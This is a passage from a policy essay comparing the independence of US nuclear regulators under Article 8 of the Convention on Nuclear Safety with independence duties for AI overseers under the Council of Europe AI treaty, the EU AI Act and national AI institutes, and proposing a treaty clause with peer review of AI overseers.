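An IRRS mission could examine the matter more thoroughly. The United States hosted one in October 2010, limited to the regulation of operating power reactors. The reviewers made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions. A follow-up in 2014 closed one recommendation and all but one of the suggestions, and in 2016 the government sent the IAEA its final response to the rest in a letter. In 2023 the other parties to the Convention challenged the United States to decide the scope and timing of a future mission.

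Neither of these missions could have examined the changes of 2025, and the United States, unlike EU members, has no duty to invite another by a fixed date. Its own experts often review other countries. The NRC says it supports more than ten IAEA review missions in an average year.

A new team could start by asking for the draft rules that the NRC sent to the White House, the White House's comments and the final versions, then checking which safety requirements had changed. Outsiders may not be able to make this comparison. At the Columbia discussion, one former official expected the commissioners' written votes to become secret, perhaps for 20 or 25 years. Until now, these votes have shown the public why each commissioner supported or opposed a rule.

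### Is it a breach?

A lawyer for the US government could argue:

1. Article 8 requires separation between the regulator's functions and those of any other body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy.
2. The federal body that promotes nuclear energy is the Department of Energy.
3. The Department of Energy has no power to grant, refuse or reverse an NRC licence.
4. The president is not a promotional body. He heads the whole executive branch, and every regulator answers to some government.
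5. The NRC's functions therefore remain effectively separate.

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Separation must be effective, so it depends on how officials reach safety decisions as well as on which agency employs them.
2. The president directs the Department of Energy and sets national goals for nuclear power.
3. He can now also dismiss the NRC's commissioners at will, and his staff review their rules.
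4. Commissioners who want to keep their jobs have a reason to let his goals influence their safety decisions.
5. The interest in promotion therefore reaches those decisions through the president, and the separation is not effective.

The government's claim that a president is not a promotional body is generally right, since otherwise almost every pro-nuclear country would be in breach. The claim is weaker when a president personally orders the regulator to encourage new plants. Critics need not show that he is a "body" in the treaty's sense, only that he passes on the Department of Energy's aims to the NRC, since he controls both.

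*Significant legal developments concerning “independent” regulatory agencies in the United States*, an article in the *Nuclear Law Bulletin*, raised this problem before the ruling in *Slaughter*. At that point, the Supreme Court had struck down removal protections only at agencies with a single head. The article warned that extending this reasoning to commissions could make the NRC look like a political or promotional actor, because the president overseeing it also sets the country's energy goals. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency publishes the *Bulletin*, so the warning also reached specialists in other countries.

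The weakest part of the critics' argument is the inference from the commissioners' incentives to their decisions. A commissioner who could lose her job may still refuse to license an unsafe reactor, and nobody has publicly documented a licence that the NRC granted because of such pressure. Crowell still told senators that the loss of staff was "unsustainable", although he did so a month before the Court's ruling. The critics' best evidence is Hanson's dismissal, because his colleagues saw a commissioner who had defended the agency's independence lose his post.

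Stein disputes that the NRC used to be independent of politics. Presidents choose its members and approve its budget requests, and they have appointed commissioners to tighten rules, to loosen them, or to stop a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress has interfered too, for example by forcing the NRC to revoke a policy on very small radiation risks. Stein considers independence from the industry essential, and he wants to protect the checks within the agency, where the staff make their own safety evaluations and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives separate, public advice.

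This is a useful correction to nostalgia about the NRC, but the president's power over the commission has still grown. A president who could only appoint commissioners had to wait for vacancies, and sitting commissioners could refuse him until their terms ended, whereas now he can dismiss them. The internal checks may also be less protective than Stein hopes, because the commissioners can overrule both the staff and the advisory committee, as the AEC's commissioners did in 1956. Stein says that outsiders, including a president's administration, should not be able to push through a project that has not passed its safety evaluation.

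Independence from the industry is also hard to separate from independence from the president. An anonymous former official at Columbia claimed that reactor start-ups that were not working with the NRC, together with backers who had access to the White House, were behind the orders of May 2025. The claim is unproven. If it is true, companies used the president to get what they could not get from the regulator.

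Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, goes further than Stein. She told ProPublica that "the regulator is no longer an independent regulator", and she has compared the danger with the collusion that preceded the Fukushima accident. The comparison only partly fits, because Japan's regulator had been too close to a utility for years, whereas the main change at the NRC is in its relationship with the White House. Her warning about the agency's legal protection is convincing, but the public evidence does not support as strong a claim about its safety decisions.

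The United States is therefore arguably, but not clearly, in breach of Article 8. A stronger case could arise from the Department of Energy's effort to license new reactors itself, which one former official feared would let companies choose their regulator. The Convention does not cover test reactors, but if the department licensed a civil power plant, it would become part of the regulatory body for that plant while also promoting nuclear energy. The case for a breach would then no longer depend on the president's role.

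### What could restrain a president

The Court's ruling gives the government another defence. Article 8 requires only "appropriate steps", and a US official could argue that protecting commissioners from dismissal is no longer a step Congress can take. A state generally cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. But American courts will not enforce a treaty that conflicts with the Constitution, so Article 8 could not have saved the commissioners' protection, and no other government could force the United States to change anything.

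The United States can still take some appropriate steps. The Court allowed the president to dismiss commissioners, but it did not require him to do so or require the White House to review safety rules. Trump could restore the NRC's exemption with another executive order. He could also promise to dismiss commissioners only on the grounds listed in the 1974 Act. That promise would not be legally binding, but breaking it would be embarrassing. These options make it harder for his government to claim that the Constitution left it no choice.

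Other governments may be reluctant to accuse the United States of a breach. The NRC has arrangements to exchange technical information with regulators in more than 50 countries and trains the staff of some of them. A small regulator that depends on this help has little to gain from making the accusation, especially when its own minister might not want such accusations to become normal.

Domestic law probably restrains the president more than Article 8 does. The NRC needs at least three commissioners to take official action, so a president who dismissed too many would stop it from approving the reactors he wanted. He needs the Senate's consent to replace them, and no more than three commissioners may belong to his party. One former official at Columbia said that if the White House objected to a draft rule, the chairman could negotiate but could not commit the other commissioners, because each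 has one vote. The former official was unsure what would happen if the disagreement continued.

Commercial interests may also help. American companies want to sell reactors abroad, and the NRC's reputation is part of what they offer. One participant at Columbia recalled that US officials visiting other countries used to ask early on whether the local regulator was truly independent. A foreign buyer could now ask the same about the NRC. Another participant pointed out that a future president who disliked nuclear power could use the same control against the industry. Several of the former officials therefore wanted the industry's main organisations to defend the NRC in public. One thought most companies agreed but were doing little about it.

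## Independence duties that already apply to AI overseers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires independent oversight of AI, but it was not in force by late October 2026. The European Union's AI Act has a similar duty that already applies. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety also requires governments to keep nuclear regulators separate from those who promote or use nuclear energy. Neither AI law requires this separation for AI overseers, the public bodies that check or enforce the safety of AI developers and their systems.

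### What Article 26 of the Framework Convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers the safety of advanced models only where those models threaten one of these.

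Article 26 of the treaty published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to "establish or designate" one or more mechanisms to oversee compliance, and to ensure that they work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. The clause resembles Article 8 of the nuclear Convention, but the two treaties differ in most details.

| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Framework Convention on AI |
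|---|---|---|
| Body required | A regulator with legal power to license and regulate plants | One or more "effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance |
| Strength of the duty | "Appropriate steps" to ensure separation | The party "shall ensure" independence |
| Independent of whom | Bodies that promote or use nuclear energy | Not specified |
| Powers | Licensing, inspection, and enforcement up to revoking a licence | "Necessary powers", with no list |
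| Means | Adequate competence, money and staff | Necessary expertise and resources |
| Stages covered | From choosing a site to decommissioning | Mostly after a system becomes available for use |
| National reports | Before each review meeting, normally every three years | Within two years of joining, then "periodically" |
| Questions from other parties | Written questions, then a country group | Left to rules that the parties have yet to write |
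| Disputes | Consultation at a meeting of the parties | Negotiation or another peaceful means |
| Notice to leave | One year | Three to four months |

The Framework Convention's duty, as written, is stricter than the nuclear treaty's, because a government cannot answer a complaint by pointing to the steps it took. But the Convention is vaguer about which powers an overseer needs. The nuclear treaty lists the power to suspend a licence, so a nuclear regulator without that power falls short of the treaty. Under the Framework Convention, a government can argue that its AI overseer needs only the power to publish advice.

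The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) is the best available guide to the word "independently", though it is not an authoritative interpretation. It calls for overseers to have "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature. It also allows for several kinds of functional independence, including oversight functions embedded in government bodies that assess or supervise AI. A unit inside a digital ministry could therefore qualify, even if its minister was also trying to attract AI companies. Under Article 8, a nuclear regulator in that position would at least have to show how the state kept promotion out of its decisions.

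This reading goes further than Article 8 in one respect, by requiring distance from the executive in general, so it could cover a president or prime minister who is not clearly a promoter. This is probably because the treaty is primarily concerned with AI used by public authorities. When an overseer examines how the police use facial recognition, the government is in roughly the position of the company that runs a reactor. The United States has signed the treaty. If it ratified, it might struggle to show that a commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is distant enough from the executive.

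In April 2023, ENNHRI and Equinet, the European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, welcomed the requirement of independence but asked the drafters for more specific safeguards in the explanatory text. They suggested following Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, which forbids supervisory authorities to seek or accept instructions (ENNHRI and Equinet, 2023). The final explanatory text for Article 26 has no such ban. It lists powers, expertise and resources as supports for independence, but does not discuss appointments, dismissal or who approves the budget.

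### Companies, research and national security

The Framework Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

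The first declarations differ on this choice. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Under Article 26, the overseer checks compliance with the treaty's obligations as each party has given effect to them, so its job varies between parties. A fully independent overseer can still have few rules to enforce against a large AI developer.

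The treaty has three further exceptions. It does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although the party must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is mostly exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

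The research exception is the largest departure from the nuclear model. A nuclear regulator starts work before construction begins, because a bad site or design is hard to correct later. A developer can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before releasing it, and the Framework Convention may not require anyone to oversee that work. The exception for testing narrows this gap. If a test system could get out of its controlled environment and into a hospital's network, for example, a government would find it hard to argue that the treaty did not apply. But someone has to know about the test first, and the treaty gives overseers no specific right to be told.

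### Reports without a peer review

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties, within two years of joining, on what it has done about public authorities and companies under Article 3. That article requires a party to apply the whole treaty to public authorities, so a full report should describe the overseer. But the reporting duty doesn't mention Article 26, so a government that preferred not to discuss its overseer's position could probably write about risk assessments instead.

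The treaty does not set up country groups or oblige governments to answer written questions. The Conference decides the format and process of the reports, and must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. It could copy the nuclear system of questions and answers, but any government could block this by objecting. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's secretary general convenes it when necessary, and must do so at the request of most of the parties or of the Council's Committee of Ministers.

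The Conference has two advantages over the nuclear review meetings. It can make specific recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. According to the Council of Europe, these are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference could therefore recommend that an overseer not report to a minister responsible for promoting AI. It can also work with campaign groups and hold public hearings, whereas the nuclear parties meet in confidential sessions closed to such groups.

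### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The EU's was still the only ratification in the Dutch Treaty Database's copy of 23 October 2026. The treaty needs four more, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. If all four had come in November 2026, the treaty would have entered into force on 1 March 2027.

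The treaty's signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but signing does not oblige them to set up an overseer. China has not signed and did not help draft the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, the Committee of Ministers could invite China to join, but only if every party consents.

Ratification often takes years, so the slow start doesn't prove that governments dislike Article 26. The nuclear Convention came into force a little over two years after its adoption. By the same point after its own adoption, in September 2026, the Framework Convention had one ratification. For now, its independence duty is useful mainly as wording that 20 states and the EU found acceptable.

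### National authorities under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all member states. Each must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. It also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Article 70 requires both to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 70*).

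The EU AI Act's rules on resources are more concrete than those in either treaty. The authorities need enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. Governments must reassess these needs every year. Every two years, starting in August 2025, governments must also report to the European Commission on the authorities' money and staff and judge whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states, which can make recommendations.

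Article 70 again relies on self-reporting, and the nuclear experience is a reason to be cautious about that. EU governments told the Commission that they had no difficulty funding their nuclear regulators, but visiting reviewers found otherwise. Under Article 70, the Commission may help authorities exchange experience, but the article does not provide for foreign regulators to visit and read their files.

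Article 70 also sets fewer independence requirements than the EU's nuclear directive. It does not require functional separation from promoters, forbid instructions from them, or guarantee the authority a budget that it manages itself. It does require members of an authority to avoid "any action incompatible with their duties", which covers at least personal conflicts of interest. EU data protection law requires "complete independence" of its authorities, but the AI Act does not use that phrase.

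Suppose a government gives market surveillance to a department of its economy ministry, which also pays subsidies to AI companies. The government could argue that the officials decide each case independently and that Article 70 requires no more. This arrangement would fail the nuclear test if the minister could overrule the officials. Otherwise, whether it passed would be arguable, as it is for a nuclear regulator under an energy minister. Article 70 therefore does not guarantee that a national authority would pass the nuclear test, although a careful government can easily set up one that does.

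Article 70 has stronger enforcement than the Framework Convention because the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaching it. As in the nuclear field, though, the Commission could much more easily prove that a country lacked an authority than that a minister had pressured one.

### The AI Office

The most advanced AI models fall under a different authority, the European Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These models can perform many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. The Commission must entrust this enforcement to its AI Office.

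The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, not a separate agency. The Office follows that department's annual management plan. Its duties include investigating companies that may have broken the rules and supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that makes the EU more competitive. It must also promote "innovation ecosystems", working with companies and start-ups.

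Its funding is similarly mixed. Its officials come from the parent department's existing staff, while the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, pays for its other staff and operations. This arrangement would not meet the IAEA's recommendation that only neutral parts of government approve a regulator's budget.

The Office does have real powers, which the EU widened in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* (2026), the Office has also had exclusive authority over certain AI systems. These include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into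 force* lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, such as AI used for law enforcement, border management or the administration of justice.

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has marked these changes in the text of the Act. For the systems now under its authority, the Office can demand documents, inspect premises, order a company to explain how a system works, and impose fines. It can add penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. For general-purpose models, the Office can run its own evaluations, and the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. By the standards applied to nuclear regulators, the Office is much better equipped than a purely advisory body.

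Some of the new rules also protect the Office's decisions from improper influence. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office does not profit from them. It may recover the cost of its work from companies that broke the rules, which gives it a small financial interest in finding a breach, limited to its costs. It must publish its decisions on breaches and on the commitments it accepts, naming the companies. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

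These protections work mainly after the Office has decided to act. If it chose not to investigate a European company that the Commission hoped would compete with American ones, there would be no fine for the Court to review. A panel of independent scientists could help by alerting the Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Office must then inform the board of member states before the Commission uses its powers to assess the matter. But the Commission "may" act on an alert and is not obliged to, so the panel, much like the American advisory committee in the 1956 breeder dispute, can warn but cannot compel action.

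The AI Office fails the nuclear separation test. It both regulates and promotes AI, as does the department above it, and the Commission has the final say over both functions. This is the single agency with two divisions, except that the 2024 decision does not require the divisions. EU law would not let a member state run its nuclear regulator this way. The Commission's lawyers could reply that it also enforces competition law while supporting European industry, which courts and companies accept, and that a separate agency would struggle to hire AI experts because they are scarce. These are reasons to tolerate the arrangement, but they do not show that promotion and regulation are separate.

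### National AI institutes

The best-known AI overseers outside the EU are government institutes that test advanced models. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. The institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also leads the government's plan to expand the country's AI industry.

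The British institute has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. It therefore lacks the legal authority that the nuclear Convention requires of a regulatory body, so the separation test barely applies. A minister who wanted a model released would not need to overrule the institute, because the institute could not block the release. If Parliament gave it that power but left it in its current place in government, its independence would be arguable, like that of a nuclear regulator under an energy minister.

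The institute's lack of these powers may also explain why its position has caused little controversy. Companies have less reason to lobby against a body that cannot stop them, and they may show it things they would hide from an inspector. But a company that expected a bad result could withdraw its cooperation, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. In the nuclear field, the IAEA's advisers would count this as dependence on the regulated industry.

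The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department changed its name and duties in June 2025. The Center tests models under voluntary agreements, but it also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The department also wanted it to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

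As the department defined it in 2025, the Center, like the British institute, lacks the powers of a regulator. It also has an explicit promotional duty, which brings it closer to the double mandate of the old Atomic Energy Commission. Giving it licensing powers without removing that duty would clearly fail the independence test for nuclear regulators. Its defenders can fairly say that a standards body was never meant to be a regulator. They can also fairly say that measuring a model's abilities does not require a neutral view of trade policy, but neutrality matters more in choosing what to measure and publish, particularly when the results could embarrass an American company or a foreign rival.

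The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not fill this gap. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, to be checked by each company's external auditor and a committee of its own board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The overseer would depend on the president as much as a nuclear commissioner does since *Slaughter*, but would have no statutory powers.

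In China, the body that resembles these institutes is separate from the regulator. Universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, partly to represent the country in international discussions. It has no power over companies, so the conclusion is the same as for the British institute.

The Cyberspace Administration of China does have that power. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Administration issued the rules with six other government bodies, including the industry ministry and the national planning commission. The rules give development and security equal weight. They do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public, a gap similar to the Framework Convention's exception for research.

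The Administration is separate from the industry ministry on the organisation chart, while the AI Office lacks even this formal separation. But promoters helped write the Administration's rules, and it answers to the same Communist Party leadership that sets the country's goals for AI. Article 8 leaves open this problem of control by the head of government. The problem is more serious here than in the United States because no independent court or opposition party can publicise interference. The Administration is arguably separate on paper, but outsiders have no good way to check whether that separation is effective.

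### The institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They share research and run joint tests, such as giving the same model similar tasks in several languages and comparing the results.

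The network does not review its members. No member has to report on its legal powers, budget or relations with ministers, and no team from the other institutes visits to examine them. Joint tests expose some weaknesses, since an institute that repeatedly misses a problem the others find will have to explain why. These tests check competence, which peer reviewers in the nuclear field often judge too kindly, and it is harder to be lenient in a shared test than in an interview. But they would not reveal that a minister had told an institute to leave a result out of its published report.

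## Could a treaty clause and peer review secure independent AI oversight?

An AI treaty could copy Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and add the protections that the nuclear clause lacks. It would require each country to separate its AI overseer from the ministries and companies that promote AI, and have overseers from other countries check that separation. Such a treaty would expose an obvious conflict of interest, but it would probably not stop a government determined to keep one unless a bad review had consequences for that government.

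### Safety reviews and weapons inspections

Writers who look to nuclear governance for a model usually mean the IAEA's weapons inspectors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the agency's safeguards as the most frequently cited model for international AI governance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise treats the inspection regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents. The AI counterparts of safeguards inspectors would presumably count chips or look for secret training runs. Nuclear safety reviewers instead examine whether a national regulator can refuse a licence that its government wants it to grant.

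Many criticisms of the nuclear analogy apply mainly to weapons inspections. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, AI capabilities give inspectors no equivalent basis for verification, so an "IAEA for AI" could copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. This is much less of a problem for reviews of AI overseers, because reviewers can find out whether a minister can overrule the people who test a model without measuring the model's abilities themselves.

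*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that private companies play a much larger part. Governments also disagree more about the dangers of AI than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, for example as a warning about what will fail. That justifies studying nuclear history, but she accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity, and copying a treaty clause is a direct transfer. For a separation clause, though, the most important similarity is that governments promote the technology they are supposed to regulate, which is as true of AI as it was of nuclear power.

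Hatz discusses international institutions and domestic safety regulation in separate sections. She doesn't mention the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which belongs in both because it is an international treaty about domestic regulators. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led jointly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, cites the Convention and its peer reviews in a footnote. But the same passage credits nuclear safety with "rigorous inspections" and cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as support. Mixing the safety and non-proliferation systems makes nuclear safety review look much tougher than it is.

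Some proposals come closer to reviewing the regulators themselves. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an international agency that would monitor countries' AI regulation, backed by an agreement not to sell the most advanced chips to countries without its certificate. The agency would also promote AI research and access to the technology, so it would have the IAEA's double mandate from the start. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, model their proposal mainly on civil aviation. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries' regulatory systems and leave national regulators to regulate companies.

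### A draft clause

The nuclear record suggests what to add to Article 8. In plain words, an AI version might read:

> 1. Each country must give an AI overseer the legal power to examine advanced AI models and their developers, and to stop a model's training, internal use or release.
> 2. No ministry, agency or company that promotes, funds or sells AI may instruct the overseer about a particular model, reverse the overseer's decisions or set its budget.
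> 3. The head of the overseer must serve a fixed term. The government may remove that person only for misconduct or incapacity, and must publish its reasons.

The second and third paragraphs forbid certain powers as well as their misuse, because foreign reviewers can find out who holds a power much more easily than whether someone abused it. A short list of criteria would tell the reviewers what evidence to look for:

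- **Authority.** The overseer can stop a model without asking anyone's permission.
- **Expertise.** Its own staff can repeat a developer's most important safety tests.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Staff hold no shares in AI companies, and they wait for a set period before working on a former employer's models or joining a company they oversaw.
- **Records.** The file on each model gives the reasons for the decision, notes any disagreement among the staff, and lists every contact with ministers about the model.
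- **Openness.** The overseer publishes its findings without clearance, except for details that would endanger security.

Each country would host a full review every three years, whether or not its government wanted one. The treaty's secretariat would choose the team from other countries' overseers. The host could correct facts but not block a finding, and the secretariat would publish the report within three months, with the host's corrections and reply. Some reviewers would return after a year. The host would therefore have much less control over the review than it has over an IRRS mission.

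### A ministry with its own AI company

Suppose a country's technology ministry owns 40 percent of a national AI company and pays for its data centre. The country's AI overseer is a 50-person directorate of the same ministry. By law its director can delay a model's release, but the company can appeal to the minister, who appoints the director and can replace her at any time. Her testers report that the company's new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, and they advise a three-month delay. She approves the release nine days later, the day after meeting with the minister.

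When the reviewers arrive in the autumn, they first ask for the law, the overseer's recent budget requests and a list of every model it has examined. Then they ask for the March file and the director's diary, and interview the testers without their managers present. They want to know whether the overseer has ever delayed a release, and whether the testers saw the final version of the model before the public did.

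The reviewers can establish three breaches within a day or two. The minister runs the company's largest investor, yet he also hears appeals, sets the overseer's budget and can dismiss its director. The reviewers do not have to show that he meant any harm. The ministry's lawyers could have argued under Article 8 that the separation was still "effective", but the draft clause leaves them little to dispute.

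The March decision is much harder to judge. The director says the company fixed the problem, and the minister says they discussed recruitment. The testers had the corrected model for one afternoon and are not sure that the fix works. The reviewers can report that the decision fails the criterion on records, because the file contains no reasons for rejecting the testers' advice. They do not know whether the minister ordered the release, so they cannot report that he did.

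The reviewers recommend moving the overseer out of the ministry and sending appeals to a court, but they can't withdraw the AI model, reinstate the testers' advice or fine anyone. Journalists and the opposition can quote the reviewers' clear finding, which may be enough to make the government act in a country where it fears them. If the government does nothing, the reviewers will record that a year later, when the company may already have replaced the model.

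A cleverer government could comply with the clause and still get its way. It could move the overseer to the justice ministry, give the director a fixed term, and then appoint someone who has spent years lobbying for the company. She would have to stay away from the company's models for a time, but she could still decide which tests the overseer develops and whom it hires. The minister would no longer control the overseer, but he would still have an interest in the company's success.

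### Which models and which powers?

A nuclear regulator can identify the plants it regulates because they are large and need a licence before construction starts. An AI treaty would have to define "advanced AI models", and most proposals do so by the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. The lowest would have covered GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, if Belfield's estimate of its training computation is right.

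Trager and colleagues would also require licences for AI companies and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. This brings AI closer to the nuclear case, because a large data centre is a building with an owner and an electricity supply. But many dangerous uses of AI don't need a large data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a few dozen training examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes. Unlike a reactor, a model can be copied and sent to many people, and anyone who has downloaded it can remove its safeguards with far less computation than any treaty threshold.

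However, the treaty only needs to settle which developers the overseer supervises, not cover every dangerous use of AI, and a threshold can serve as a first filter. A government might set the threshold just above its national company's latest model, but reviewers would easily notice this. The clause would therefore protect the oversight of a few large developers but do little about modified copies of their models.

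The institutes' lack of powers is a bigger problem. The British and American institutes test models only under voluntary agreements, so they could not stop anything even if they were separated from their ministries. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of such institutes could decide that a model was too risky, and governments would then have to pause its development. The institutes' independence would then matter a great deal, yet none of the provisions the proposal lists would keep them separate from ministries that promote AI. Trager and colleagues want their organisation to check that a country has adopted the international standards in law and can enforce them, but they do not list the regulator's independence among the things to certify. A clause on independence borrowed from nuclear safety would fill this gap in both proposals.

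### Independence without agreed standards

IRRS teams check a regulator against detailed standards, and a regulator can often check a plant against a numerical target. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. AI overseers have no comparable figure. According to Scholefield and colleagues, small changes in how testers word a question can significantly alter a model's results, and the British institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Experts also disagree about the burden of proof. Some want developers to show that a model is safe before they continue, while others expect governments to act only on convincing evidence of danger.

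If nobody knows what a good safety decision looks like, reviewers may be unable to tell a captured overseer from an honest one that accepts more risk. In the imagined country, the director could say that an uncertain danger didn't justify a three-month delay, and some respected experts would agree with her.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because independence matters most when the evidence is unclear. In the 1956 breeder dispute, the AEC's advisers said only that they did not know enough, and the commissioners had a political reason to resolve the doubt in the project's favour. Even if reviewers don't know the right answer, they can ask who resolved the doubt and what that person stood to gain.

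Peer reviewers would still struggle with an overseer that sets easy tests and then follows its own rules perfectly. One partial remedy is the safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies the dangers and presents evidence that it has kept them below an agreed level. Nuclear plant operators write similar documents. Reviewers could read a few safety cases and see whether the overseer had challenged the weak steps in each argument. But this takes expertise and only works if the overseer and the reviewers agree on how much risk is acceptable.

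### Three-year reviews of a fast-moving industry

AI developers now replace their leading models within months, so a three-year cycle seems far too slow. The technical rules would have to change much faster. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want governments to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months.

But the reviewers examine the overseer, and the laws on who can dismiss its head do not change with every model. The treaty could contain the lasting duties, such as separation, and leave thresholds and tests to an annex that the parties could amend by vote. Framework conventions similarly put general duties in the treaty and details in later protocols.

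A regulator's position can change quickly. In the United States, the White House took control of the NRC's rule-making and dismissed a commissioner within about four months. The treaty should therefore require a short extra review after events such as the dismissal of the overseer's head, a large budget cut, or a release that the overseer's own testers had opposed. The government would have to report these events within 30 days.

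Even this would rarely be soon enough to stop a bad release. If the company in the example had released its model for download, users would have had copies for months before any foreign reviewer read the file. Only the national overseer could have acted in time, so peer review can at most protect the overseer's ability to act next time.

### Access to secrets

The March file might describe how to attack a hospital's computers and might also reveal how the company trained its model. A government would have good reasons to keep both from foreign officials. Trager and colleagues warn that countries with weaker AI industries might use an international body to learn the leaders' technical secrets, which they say is believed to have happened at the IAEA. A method that made training ten times more efficient would be very valuable to a rival. Rival governments have also struggled to share information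 about nuclear safety. Hatz cites a study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust.

Most of the review would not need secret information, because the law, the budget and the rules on dismissal are public or could be. Trager and colleagues would have each country's own regulator examine its companies, so that the most sensitive knowledge stays within that country. For other sensitive information, they point to how the IAEA handles intelligence from its members. It limits access to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes leaks. Governments can also brief its director general in private.

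These methods work less well for judging whether the director had a good reason to overrule her testers, which is what reviewers of the March decision most want to know. That depends on whether the company had really fixed the flaw, and the ministry could black out the pages that would show this. A judge with a security clearance could check that the ministry had hidden only genuine secrets. That would help in a country with independent judges, but a foreign team would still have to rely on someone else's word about the most important evidence. Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle to judging individual decisions, but only a minor one to checking who controls the overseer.

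### The countries that host the developers

An AI treaty could have as many members as the Convention on Nuclear Safety and still leave out most of the industry. Gomes reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent. Scholefield and colleagues conclude that the treaty they propose would be effective only if both countries joined.

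Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the draft clause, because both governments promote AI as a source of national power. The clause's third paragraph would also probably be unconstitutional in the United States after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because an overseer that can stop a model's release would exercise executive power. In China, the same party leadership directs both the regulators and the promotion of the industry. The parties could weaken the paragraph to require only published reasons for a dismissal and an immediate review. This would give an American or Chinese overseer some protection, but not enough to defy a determined leader.

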